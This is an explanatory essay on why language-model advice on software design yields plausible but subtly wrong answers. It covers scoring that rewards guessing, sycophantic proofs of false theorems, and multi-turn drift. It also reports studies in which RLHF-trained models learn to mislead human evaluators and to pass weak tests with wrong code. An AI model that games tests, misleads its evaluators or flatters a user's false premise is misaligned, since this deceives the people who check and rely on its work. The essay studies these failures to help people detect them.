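The result is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which is an error.) A model with a 60 percent chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. With an 80 percent chance it would average 0.2 points, so it should answer. If *t* is zero, a wrong answer loses nothing and the expected score is *p*, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

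Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one declines to answer and the other guesses, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Without a penalty, the guessing model leads by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses one point, the guessing model falls to 40 while the other stays at 60. If each loses three points, the guessing model falls to −20.

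Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 software problems from GitHub and counts a fix as right if it passes the software's tests. A fix that fails and a reply that admits uncertainty both score zero. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6 points, but one that doesn't help the user gets only 3 or 4, which is probably what "I don't know" would score.

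*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, reports results for four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also tests a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

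| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models. Claude Opus 4.5 also ranks last on accuracy by a wide margin, although it gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

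Instructions can have a similar effect on a single model. When GPT-5-mini received the questions without any scoring rule, it declined 63.2 percent of them and got 20.8 percent wrong. When the researchers told it that wrong answers would not be penalized, it declined 1.5 percent and got 76.7 percent wrong. Its right answers rose only from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. Instructions are less effective at discouraging guesses. When the researchers announced a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each error, all four of the larger models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

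These experiments show that accuracy scores favour guessing and that models respond to a stated scoring rule. They don't show how much of the guessing comes from developers' use of such scores, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models under different rules. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers choose data and methods by these scores, so the scores probably have some influence.

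The same incentive applies to design advice, though the error rates don't, because SimpleQA tests obscure facts and the researchers gave the models no search tool. The best first reply to a design question is often another question, such as what happens if the payment service crashes after it charges the card. Right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for asking, and a multiple-choice test of architecture doesn't allow it.

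### From useless answers to plausible ones

Earlier models failed in more visible ways. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023, with the GPT models ranging from the smallest GPT-3 to GPT-4. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered geography and science questions, and transformed data such as lists and schedules. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (giving no real answer).

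Later models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided fewer questions, until GPT-4 avoided almost none, and wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance. Some of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in pairs with the same pretraining, but only one model in each pair was trained further to follow instructions. The models with further training avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers, so pretraining alone doesn't account for the change.

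Much of the early models' avoidance was text that nobody could read as an answer, so it isn't evidence that they were more honest. An unrelated sentence is obviously not the answer to an addition problem, but someone has to check a wrong number of about the right length to catch the error. The researchers also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' responses. These people reliably caught wrong answers on easy additions and many of the anagrams, but on almost no other type or difficulty of question.

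Avoidance did not keep falling steadily. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason at length before answering, declined more questions than the GPT-4o models. But in the 2026 runs by Kalai and colleagues, the later o4-mini declined only 2.6 percent of questions and got 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini declined 63.2 percent and got 20.8 percent wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of its questions, and Gemini 3 Pro declined about 1 percent. How often a model declines now seems to depend more on its developer and version than on its date, so an engineer can't assume that a newer model will decline more often. None of these tests included requests for design advice.

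### Training on people's approval

In RLHF, human raters compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that this reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which an informed rater would recognise. But raters can't mark down an error they don't notice, and they may even prefer the answer that contains it if it is better written or agrees with the user. RLHF can also weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. The pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning.

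*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such training makes errors harder to catch. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of such work had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. For each task, the researchers used 250 questions with known answers to compare the models before and after training.

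| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are percentage points. In relative terms, false acceptance rose by about 60 percent in both cases. People's overall approval of the models' answers also rose, by 6 to 14 points, although the answers were correct barely more often. After training, the reading model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing.

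The reading results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each passage to a small part of its length before giving it to the language model. By GPT-4o's assessment, about 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Because the language model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward almost nothing except persuasive writing.

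Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment that used general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, passing 70 percent, instead of falling as it had originally. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result, which also depended on the older model or its instructions. They reran only this one setting and did no study with human judges, so they have no direct evidence on false acceptance.

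Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that developers with less computing power often shorten texts. They had never instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded them for it. Both sides accept that training on people's approval can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows it happening under normal conditions.

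The criticism is strong enough that the 24-point figure shouldn't be used to estimate RLHF's effect on current models. But the faulty set-up resembles design advice in some ways. A person who rates an answer about databases usually can't see how the system will behave after a year of growing traffic, and the model often knows only part of the team's situation. If a judge can't tell which answer is right, the reward has to depend on something else, such as clear writing or a confident tone. Nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in architecture advice.

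### Training against automatic tests

Pretraining largely optimises language models for plausibility rather than correctness, and RLHF partly does, but developers also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. If the marking is sound, a plausible wrong answer gets no reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, which for programs meant passing every available test (34 per problem on average), the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

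Reasoning can also remove errors that come from the way a model represents text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted one D.

However, training against tests removes only the errors that the tests detect, and they detect obvious errors most easily. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, 30 obviously and 10 subtly. Training might remove 27 of the obvious errors and one of the subtle ones. The model would then give only 12 wrong answers, but nine of them would be subtle, raising the subtle share from a quarter to three-quarters. An engineer would be better off with this model but would see far fewer of the obvious errors that warn of other problems.

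In that example the number of subtle errors fell slightly, but it can rise if the tests are weak. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing only the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Before this training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They also had a more tangled structure and fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. Before the training, the model's program had failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

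This result is better evidence than the reading results, though the experiment's code had problems here too. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. Real training uses many more than two tests, so the size of the effect would probably be different there, but the same mechanism applies wherever the tests leave something out.

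Software tests usually leave much of the architecture unchecked. The online shop's double charge, for example, shows up only in a test that crashes the payment service at the wrong moment. Developers could include such crashes in training so that it rewards the right design. Running costs and how easily another team can change the system are much harder to test quickly, because they take months to show.

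When no program can test an answer, developers can have a person or another model grade it against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this method in medicine by inserting clinically meaningful errors into answers to three sets of medical questions, then comparing the rubric scores of the original and altered versions. In all three sets, the most common result was a tie, and sometimes the altered version scored higher.

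The study is about grading rather than training, and medical rubrics may differ from those for software design. But training on tied scores would not teach a model to prefer the correct answer. A rubric for the payment question could award points for mentioning crashes, retries and exactly-once processing, and the wrong design could earn all of them. The rubric could deduct points for relying on Kafka to prevent double charges only if its writer knew about that error in advance.

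## How a wrong assumption takes hold in a long conversation

Engineers rarely put every requirement in their first message. Architecture discussions usually take many rounds, so the requirements can come out one by one. A model usually answers the first message anyway, so it has to guess whatever the engineer left out.

### A guess about traffic

Suppose a company monitors refrigerators in pharmacies. An engineer asks a model which database should store the temperature readings but doesn't say how many readings there will be. The model assumes heavy traffic and recommends Cassandra, a database that spreads data over several machines and can accept new records at a very high rate. Its answer mentions "your high write volume" only in passing.

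The model would have prevented the error if it had asked in this first turn how many refrigerators would report and how often. The engineer would have said 1,200, every five minutes. That is four readings a second, which an ordinary relational database such as PostgreSQL can easily handle on one machine.

Instead, the engineer's second message asks how to lay out the tables, and the model designs them for Cassandra. In the third turn, the engineer adds that inspectors will want reports combining the readings with repair records. Cassandra can't join tables, so the model adds a second database for reports and a program that copies data into it. In the fourth turn, the engineer asks what happens if the copying fails, and the model adds a message queue. The engineer gives the number of refrigerators only in the fifth turn, when asking about costs. That number undermines the whole design, but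 the model uses it only to size the machines and says three small ones will be enough.

Every reply after the first makes sense if the volume is high. Cassandra does lack joins, and the reports do need to run somewhere. An engineer who checks the latest step will find it correct, and the reasoning is consistent back to a requirement that nobody stated. The finished system would work, but choosing Cassandra is still an error, because an architect who had picked it for its write capacity would drop it on learning the actual volume.

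A model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Labels mark who wrote each message, but a model can still treat its own guess as one of the user's requirements. By the fifth turn of the example, most of the text is about a Cassandra design, and the figure that contradicts it appears once.

### The same task, whole and in parts

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models perform when information arrives gradually. They split each of 600 tasks that a program could score into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers. A language model played the user and revealed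 at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever piece fitted the conversation.

As a control, the researchers also gave models all the pieces at once in a bulleted list. They ran each task ten times in each form on 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, had these average scores out of 100:

| Task | Whole | As a list | In parts |
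|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models and tasks, scores were 39 percent lower when the information came in parts. When models got the same reworded parts together in a list, they kept 95 percent of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the split version, because a model could answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt.

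Laban and colleagues divided the loss into lower ability and lower consistency. They measured ability as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, and inconsistency as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16 percent, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two engineers who give a model the same facts in separate conversations could therefore get very different results.

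This division makes the loss of ability look small. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, a model gets the maximum ability score even if it succeeds in only two of ten runs. An engineer usually has one conversation about a design, so the average score is more relevant.

Early answers seem to be part of the problem. On four of the six kinds of task, models usually attempted a full answer in the first turn. On the other two, Python and arithmetic, models averaged 30.9 points when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The researchers didn't control when the models answered, so differences between the problems may explain some of this gap. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct Python functions were 27 percent longer than those written from whole instructions, which suggests models kept material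 from earlier guesses.

The position of a fact in the conversation also mattered. When the user supplied documents over eight turns, 20 percent of the citations in the final summaries were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8 percent each for the second and third turns. A model may just as easily neglect a constraint that an engineer mentions once, midway through a discussion.

None of the tasks was architectural, and Laban and colleagues describe the experiment in the 2026 version of their paper as a stress test rather than a measurement of natural conversation. The simulated user eventually supplied every fact, whereas a real engineer might never mention the number of refrigerators, but might also spot the wrong guess and correct it at once. Models' performance didn't drop on a translation task in which each turn added two sentences, because new sentences didn't change the earlier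 ones. Architecture is more like the tasks on which models did badly, since one new requirement can change the whole design.

### Newer models

Models have improved since then, though unevenly. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33 percent, though some lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same six kinds of task and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16, compared with 19 for the much older GPT-4o. Grok had the highest score on whole tasks but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on whole tasks is a poor guide to how it handles a long conversation.

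Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, separately tested several ways a request can develop over a conversation. GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent of arithmetic problems when it received them whole, and 96 percent when the user held back some details and revealed them in two later steps. On difficult web searches, however, the same kind of delay lowered its score from 65 to 46 percent. Two switches between related tasks lowered the arithmetic score more than the delay did, to 87.5 percent, and a mixture of two delayed details, two corrections and two switches lowered it to 80.5 percent.

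Some of these failures happened because the model lost track of the request. When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 98 percent of the time after two delayed details but only 82 percent after two switches. Design discussions switch often, for example from choosing a database to planning its deployment. Their priorities also change. In the hotel-booking discussion, ChatGPT kept Docker in its plan after latency had become the top priority.

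### The effect of the model's own replies

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own words cause later failures by editing finished conversations. For each earlier reply in turn, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write all its later replies again. Of 157 failed conversations about tasks with right and wrong answers, 48 percent contained at least one reply that, when replaced, led to a correct final answer.

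That figure overstates the effect, because the researchers tried removing about six replies per conversation, and a model may succeed on a second attempt by chance. For 40 conversations with a small Qwen model, they had the model rewrite its later replies without any edit to the conversation. Removing a reply raised the score by an average of eight points over this baseline. It helped in 57 of 219 cases and hurt in 35. So earlier replies cause some failures, but probably far fewer than half.

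Deleting all the earlier replies rescued 51 percent of the failed conversations but spoiled 15 percent of the successful ones. It also lowered scores on code, where earlier replies often contain useful work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in real conversations. Responses were often just as good when the model saw only short summaries of its earlier replies. When it saw the full replies, it sometimes repeated their false statements and faulty reasoning.

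### When the engineer supplies the wrong assumption

An engineer who starts by asking how to set up Cassandra for the refrigerator readings has already made the wrong choice. A model that just answers will produce much the same design as before. The model needs to challenge the premise, and sycophancy makes that less likely.

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured this tendency in mathematics, where a premise can be provably false. They took problems from 2025 competitions and had a model turn each into a false but plausible statement. For example, one problem asked for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none. After a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked the changes, 501 problems remained.

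GPT-5 offered a proof of the false statement in 28.5 percent of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1 percent. Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this. Even the small model Qwen3-4B disproved the vast majority of the false statements when asked for a disproof, but it often tried to prove them when asked for a proof, so its answer depended heavily on what the user seemed to believe.

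Among problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47 percent of the false versions when it couldn't solve the original, compared with 21 percent when it could. If the same is true of design, a model will be least likely to challenge an engineer's wrong assumption on the questions it is worst at answering. Stronger models should do better on these problems. The percentages don't carry over to design, though, because premises about architecture are rarely as clear-cut as a false theorem.

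*BrokenMath* doesn't test what happens when a user pushes back on a correct answer. *Are you sure?* (2023), an older experiment by Laban and other researchers, found that models performed worse when challenged on their answers. In design, though, an objection may contain a new fact, and then the model ought to change its advice. Tack and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 followed users' corrections well, scoring 97 percent on arithmetic after two corrections, but their test included only corrections the model should have accepted.

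Suppose the model recommends PostgreSQL and the engineer replies that it can't handle sensor data. If the model agrees and switches to Cassandra, later turns will build on the engineer's mistake, just as they would on a guess by the model. It would be better for the model to ask how many readings the engineer expects, since they can't settle the disagreement without that number.

### Restating requirements and asking questions

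Restating the requirements recovers some of the loss. GPT-4o's average on four kinds of task rose from 59 to 65 points when the simulated user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and to 77 when the user waited until the end, said that the earlier answers were wrong, and listed everything once. It averaged 93 when given the tasks whole. Tack and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches from 65 to 75 percent by restating the current request at each turn. It scored 80 percent when given whole requests.

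The scores for the bulleted lists suggest that starting a new conversation works better. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarize everything the user has said, then using that summary to start the new conversation. In a design discussion, the engineer should read the summary first. If it includes the guess "high write volume", that guess will enter the new conversation as a stated requirement, and the model will be even less likely to correct it.

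Telling GPT-4o that it could ask questions raised its average score by only about one point. Training has a much larger effect. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask when details were missing, and then to give the answer they would have given with all the information at once. On arithmetic problems split into parts, the trained models scored 92 to 100 percent as high as the original models did when given the same information in a single message. Before training, splitting the problems had lowered the models' scores by at least 31 percent.

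This is good evidence that models can learn to avoid the problem. But a missing number is easier to notice in an arithmetic problem, which can't be solved without it, than in a question about databases, which has a plausible answer even without a traffic figure.

Models can also learn to judge when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), a language model trained to seek clarification, asked a question on 86 percent of vague requests. Across both vague and complete requests, it decided correctly whether to ask 84 percent of the time. Knowing what to ask is harder, and *AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that constraints are a weak point. It estimates how much agents would gain if they received the information they ask for. When the goal was unclear, the share of work completed would rise by 15.4 points. When a constraint was unclear, completion would rise by only 1.2 points and compliance with constraints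 by 4.5. Agents' questions may help less with constraints because an agent can finish a job without knowing them.

*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, warns that too many questions can waste the user's effort and fill the conversation with irrelevant information. Some questions also have no answer yet. For example, a new company may not know how much traffic to expect. In that case the model can state its assumption and say what would change its advice. It might recommend PostgreSQL unless the company expects tens of thousands of readings a second. The engineer can then compare that figure with the load from 1,200 refrigerators that report every five minutes.

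## Why design errors surface late

After a conversation about a design ends, the team starts building and has more chances to catch a wrong decision. An early failed build sets the team back a few minutes, but a database that turns out to be wrong after two years forces a migration. Design errors tend to get past the quick, early checks because those mostly test whether the parts work, and all the parts of a bad design can work.

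### From the first reading to years of maintenance

The table lists, in rough order, the points at which design errors are detected. Most of the examples come from the online shop, the hotel-booking application and the refrigerator monitor.

| Point | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answer | Contradictions and claims the reader knows to be false | A plan that exceeds the stated budget |
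| Compiling the program | Missing libraries, wrong names, mismatched types | The nonexistent library for preventing duplicate charges |
| Automated tests | Wrong results in situations somebody wrote a test for | A new payment key for every attempt, if a test sends one order twice |
| Review by a colleague | Conflicts with what the colleague knows about the system | Knative for a team that never asked for serverless operation |
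| Load | Too little capacity, long delays | Istio's sidecar mode where latency matters most |
| Failure of a component | Lost or repeated work | Kafka's exactly-once setting as protection against double charges |
| Years of maintenance | High running costs, a structure that resists change | Cassandra for four readings a second |

Teams order their checks differently, and many review code before they run the full tests. Passing one check is also weak evidence that a design will pass the next. Cassandra would do very well in a load test of the refrigerator monitor, and the mistake of choosing it would only later create extra maintenance work for the team.

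Some errors never surface, such as the specification that needlessly ruled out using Linkerd with Docker.

### Two errors that looked fine in review

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a false diagnosis that almost convinced the person best placed to reject it. A developer ran Vendetect, the security company's program for finding code copied between two repositories, and it crashed. The developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that replaced the recursion with a loop.

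Deep recursion can crash a Python program, and the reviewer, who had written the function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The change stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty, and its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, were failing.

The function had never been at fault, because its inputs kept the recursion to a few levels, so Claude had broken working code to fix a nonexistent problem. The error came from two files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in a capital letter. macOS treats such names as identical by default, so the version-control program Git reported an error, and Vendetect printed it with a long technical trace.

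Running the program exposed the mistake after reading the explanation had failed to. Without unit tests, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for longer, because a broken plagiarism detector that prints nothing looks the same as a working one that has found no plagiarism. A design document has no unit tests, so an equally plausible but false argument about a design can't be caught until one of the later points.

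The other error reached the running system. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, Schneier (2025) describes how a model changed the word "break" to "continue" while moving a block of code from one file to another. In a loop, "break" ends the repetition and "continue" starts the next round. The word was in the code that logged an error, so instead of logging the error and stopping, the program looped forever and crashed the system.

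A reviewer can easily miss an error in moved code because the code looks as if somebody has already approved it. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the error either, because the program reaches the faulty line only after something else has gone wrong. One commenter on Schneier's post was surprised that the team had relied on people to check the change, and another pointed out that tests often skip error handling.

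A design error may surface only with an unusual input, just as it may surface only after an unusual event. Trail of Bits had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 translate a C function that adds one to a whole number into Python. All three gave the same translation, which matches the original except at the largest number the C type can hold, where C leaves the result undefined and Python returns a larger number. A test with everyday numbers would not reveal this difference, and whether it is an error depends on what the original programmer intended.

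### Waiting for a crash

In the online shop, a customer pays twice only if the payment service crashes after charging the card but before Kafka records the charge. Without such a crash, the flawed design behaves exactly like a correct one. Customers would pay the same even with the exactly-once setting off, because Kafka's default, which Confluent describes as at-least-once, also handles each order once when nothing fails. A team that tries out the setting when nothing fails will therefore see each customer charged once, as it hoped.

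The error can take years to appear. Suppose the shop processes 8,640 orders a day, one at a time, and the gap between the charge and the record lasts a tenth of a second. The service then spends 864 seconds a day in the gap, or 1 percent of the time. If it crashes once a month at a random moment, the shop can expect one double charge in about eight years. With ten times as many orders, the gap takes up 10 percent of the day and the expected wait falls to ten months. The error therefore becomes more likely to appear as the business grows and the design becomes harder to change.

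Batches make each crash worse. If the service charges 50 orders before it saves its position, and it crashes after the thirtieth charge, it bills 30 customers a second time when it restarts.

Programs written by people fail in similar ways. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used data systems, including Cassandra and HDFS. Of these failures, 77 percent required more than one event, and in 88 percent of that group the order of events mattered. In 24 percent of the 198 failures, one of the required events was a machine becoming unreachable. Other faults appeared as systems grew. HBase, one of the five systems, splits a table only once it passes a certain size, so a fault in the splitting can stay hidden while the table is small.

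These systems had already been through unit tests, random error injection and automatic bug-finding tools. Yet Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test could reproduce 77 percent of the failures, and that reproducing 98 percent of them took no more than three machines. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 92 percent happened because the program mishandled an error it had correctly detected. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have found the fault in 58 percent of those 48 failures.

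An error that surfaces late may still be easy to reproduce. Someone who kills the payment service just after a charge will find the double payment in seconds, but only an engineer who already suspects the gap is likely to write that test. The study can't show what share of faults testing normally catches, because its sample contains only faults that testing missed. Most of those faults were in code rather than bad architectural decisions.

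The system printed an explicit failure message in 76 percent of these failures, but Kafka reports no failure after a double charge, so the first warning will probably be a customer's complaint.

### Decisions that later requirements expose

Maintenance tests a design decision by adding requirements that nobody foresaw, but most coding benchmarks stop as soon as the program works. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents based on 15 models build programs in three to eight stages, extending their own earlier code without knowing what later stages would require. One task begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds the whole tool around Python can pass the first stage and then have to rewrite its code repeatedly.

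No agent completed any of the 36 tasks. The best agent, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the 196 stages, although it passed the tests of the main requested features at 66.8 percent. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last. In 77 percent of runs, the code's complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex, which makes later changes harder. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but did not slow its decline in quality.

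Early decisions explain only part of these scores. Later stages may be harder, and the strict count includes all earlier tests, so one early mistake can fail every later stage. No human team did the same tasks, though the researchers found that 473 open-source Python repositories deteriorated less often and by smaller margins than the agents' code. The models are also older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The relevant result for design advice is that problems appear late, because a poor structure can pass every test at the stage where the agent chooses it.

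### What companies report

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that faults in AI-written code often appear after release, but every sponsor sells something meant to help:

- Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. As Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports, 81 percent had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months.
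- Qodo, which sells code review, commissioned a survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders. Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox* puts the share of organisations with an AI-related incident at 89 percent.
- Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging live systems, drew on 200 leaders for *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026*. It says that 43 percent of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production after passing the earlier tests.
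- New Relic, which sells monitoring, surveyed 200 US technology managers. In Tarre's *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (2026), 94 percent rated AI-written code above human code at review, and 78 percent reported more incidents once it was live.

The incident figures sound worse than they are. If a company releases 500 AI-written changes in six months and one in 300 causes an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 81 percent. A company whose engineers wrote all their code by hand could easily report an incident too.

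New Relic's result is the most interesting, because subtle errors would produce this combination of good reviews and bad outcomes. But the respondents were managers with authority to buy software, giving their impressions, and incidents can also rise because a company releases more code. These figures are weak evidence that late faults are common. None of them separates design errors from coding mistakes, so they don't show how often a model's design advice causes late faults.

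### How many errors survive

The number of errors that get past a check depends on how many there are of each kind and how well the check catches that kind:

*S* = Σ *n*ₖ(1 − *d*ₖ)

Here *S* is the number of errors that survive, *n*ₖ is the number of errors of kind *k*, and *d*ₖ is the detection rate for that kind.

Suppose a set of designs contains 16 obvious errors, of which a reader catches 95 percent, and 4 subtle errors, of which the reader catches 25 percent. On average, the reader misses 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 obvious errors and 4 × 0.75 = 3 subtle ones. Now suppose a better model makes an average of 1.6 obvious errors and 2 subtle ones in the same set, and the reader catches each kind at the same rate as before.

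| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 20 | 3.6 |
| Obvious errors that survive | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Subtle errors that survive | 3 | 1.5 |
| All errors that survive | 3.8 | 1.58 |
| Overall detection rate | 81% | 56% |

The team is better off with the better model because fewer than half as many errors survive. If surviving errors do similar damage in both cases, total harm falls by more than half. But the remaining errors are harder to catch on average, so a manager who looked only at the detection rate would conclude that the reader had become careless.

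People tend to become less vigilant when errors are rare, but in this example the gain would survive that. Even if the reader stopped checking altogether, 3.6 errors would remain, which is still fewer than 3.8. The gain would disappear if the team asked the better model for 2.4 times as many designs, since about 3.8 errors would then remain again. Teams do seem to be producing more. In a survey sponsored by the code-review company CodeRabbit, half of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least a quarter since they adopted AI tools (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

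When errors pass through several checks in turn, the share that survives them all is the product of the shares each check misses. Suppose automated tests come after the reading and catch 90 percent of the remaining obvious errors but only 10 percent of the subtle ones. The better model's surviving errors then fall to 0.008 obvious and 1.35 subtle, so nearly all of them are subtle.

That calculation assumes that tests catch the errors the reader missed at least as often as they catch others. In practice they often catch them less often, because an engineer who never thought of a crash after the charge won't write a test for one. Reviewers can share a blind spot too. In the CodeRabbit survey, 47 percent said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones.

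### One success and sixteen

To use this arithmetic, a team needs to know how many errors its model makes. It will usually judge from experience, and the number will seem small if the model has answered well so far. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single success can overstate a model's reliability. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right all 16 times if it tried each question in a group four times.

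The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try but averaged only 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was about seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2 percent against 97.8) and 29 points behind when all 16 had to be right (63.0 against 92.4).

If Astra's errors were random, a 97.8 percent success rate per try would give it about a 70 percent chance (0.978¹⁶) of getting 16 tries in a row right. It did much better because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Repeating a question would therefore seldom expose an error, but changing a detail might. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. Different models also tended to fail on the same question, and in one group 15 of the 18 models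 failed the same version.

The 85.8 percent is not an estimate for design advice, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, the models had no tools, and 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images. People working alone and without tools answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test them on the variants.

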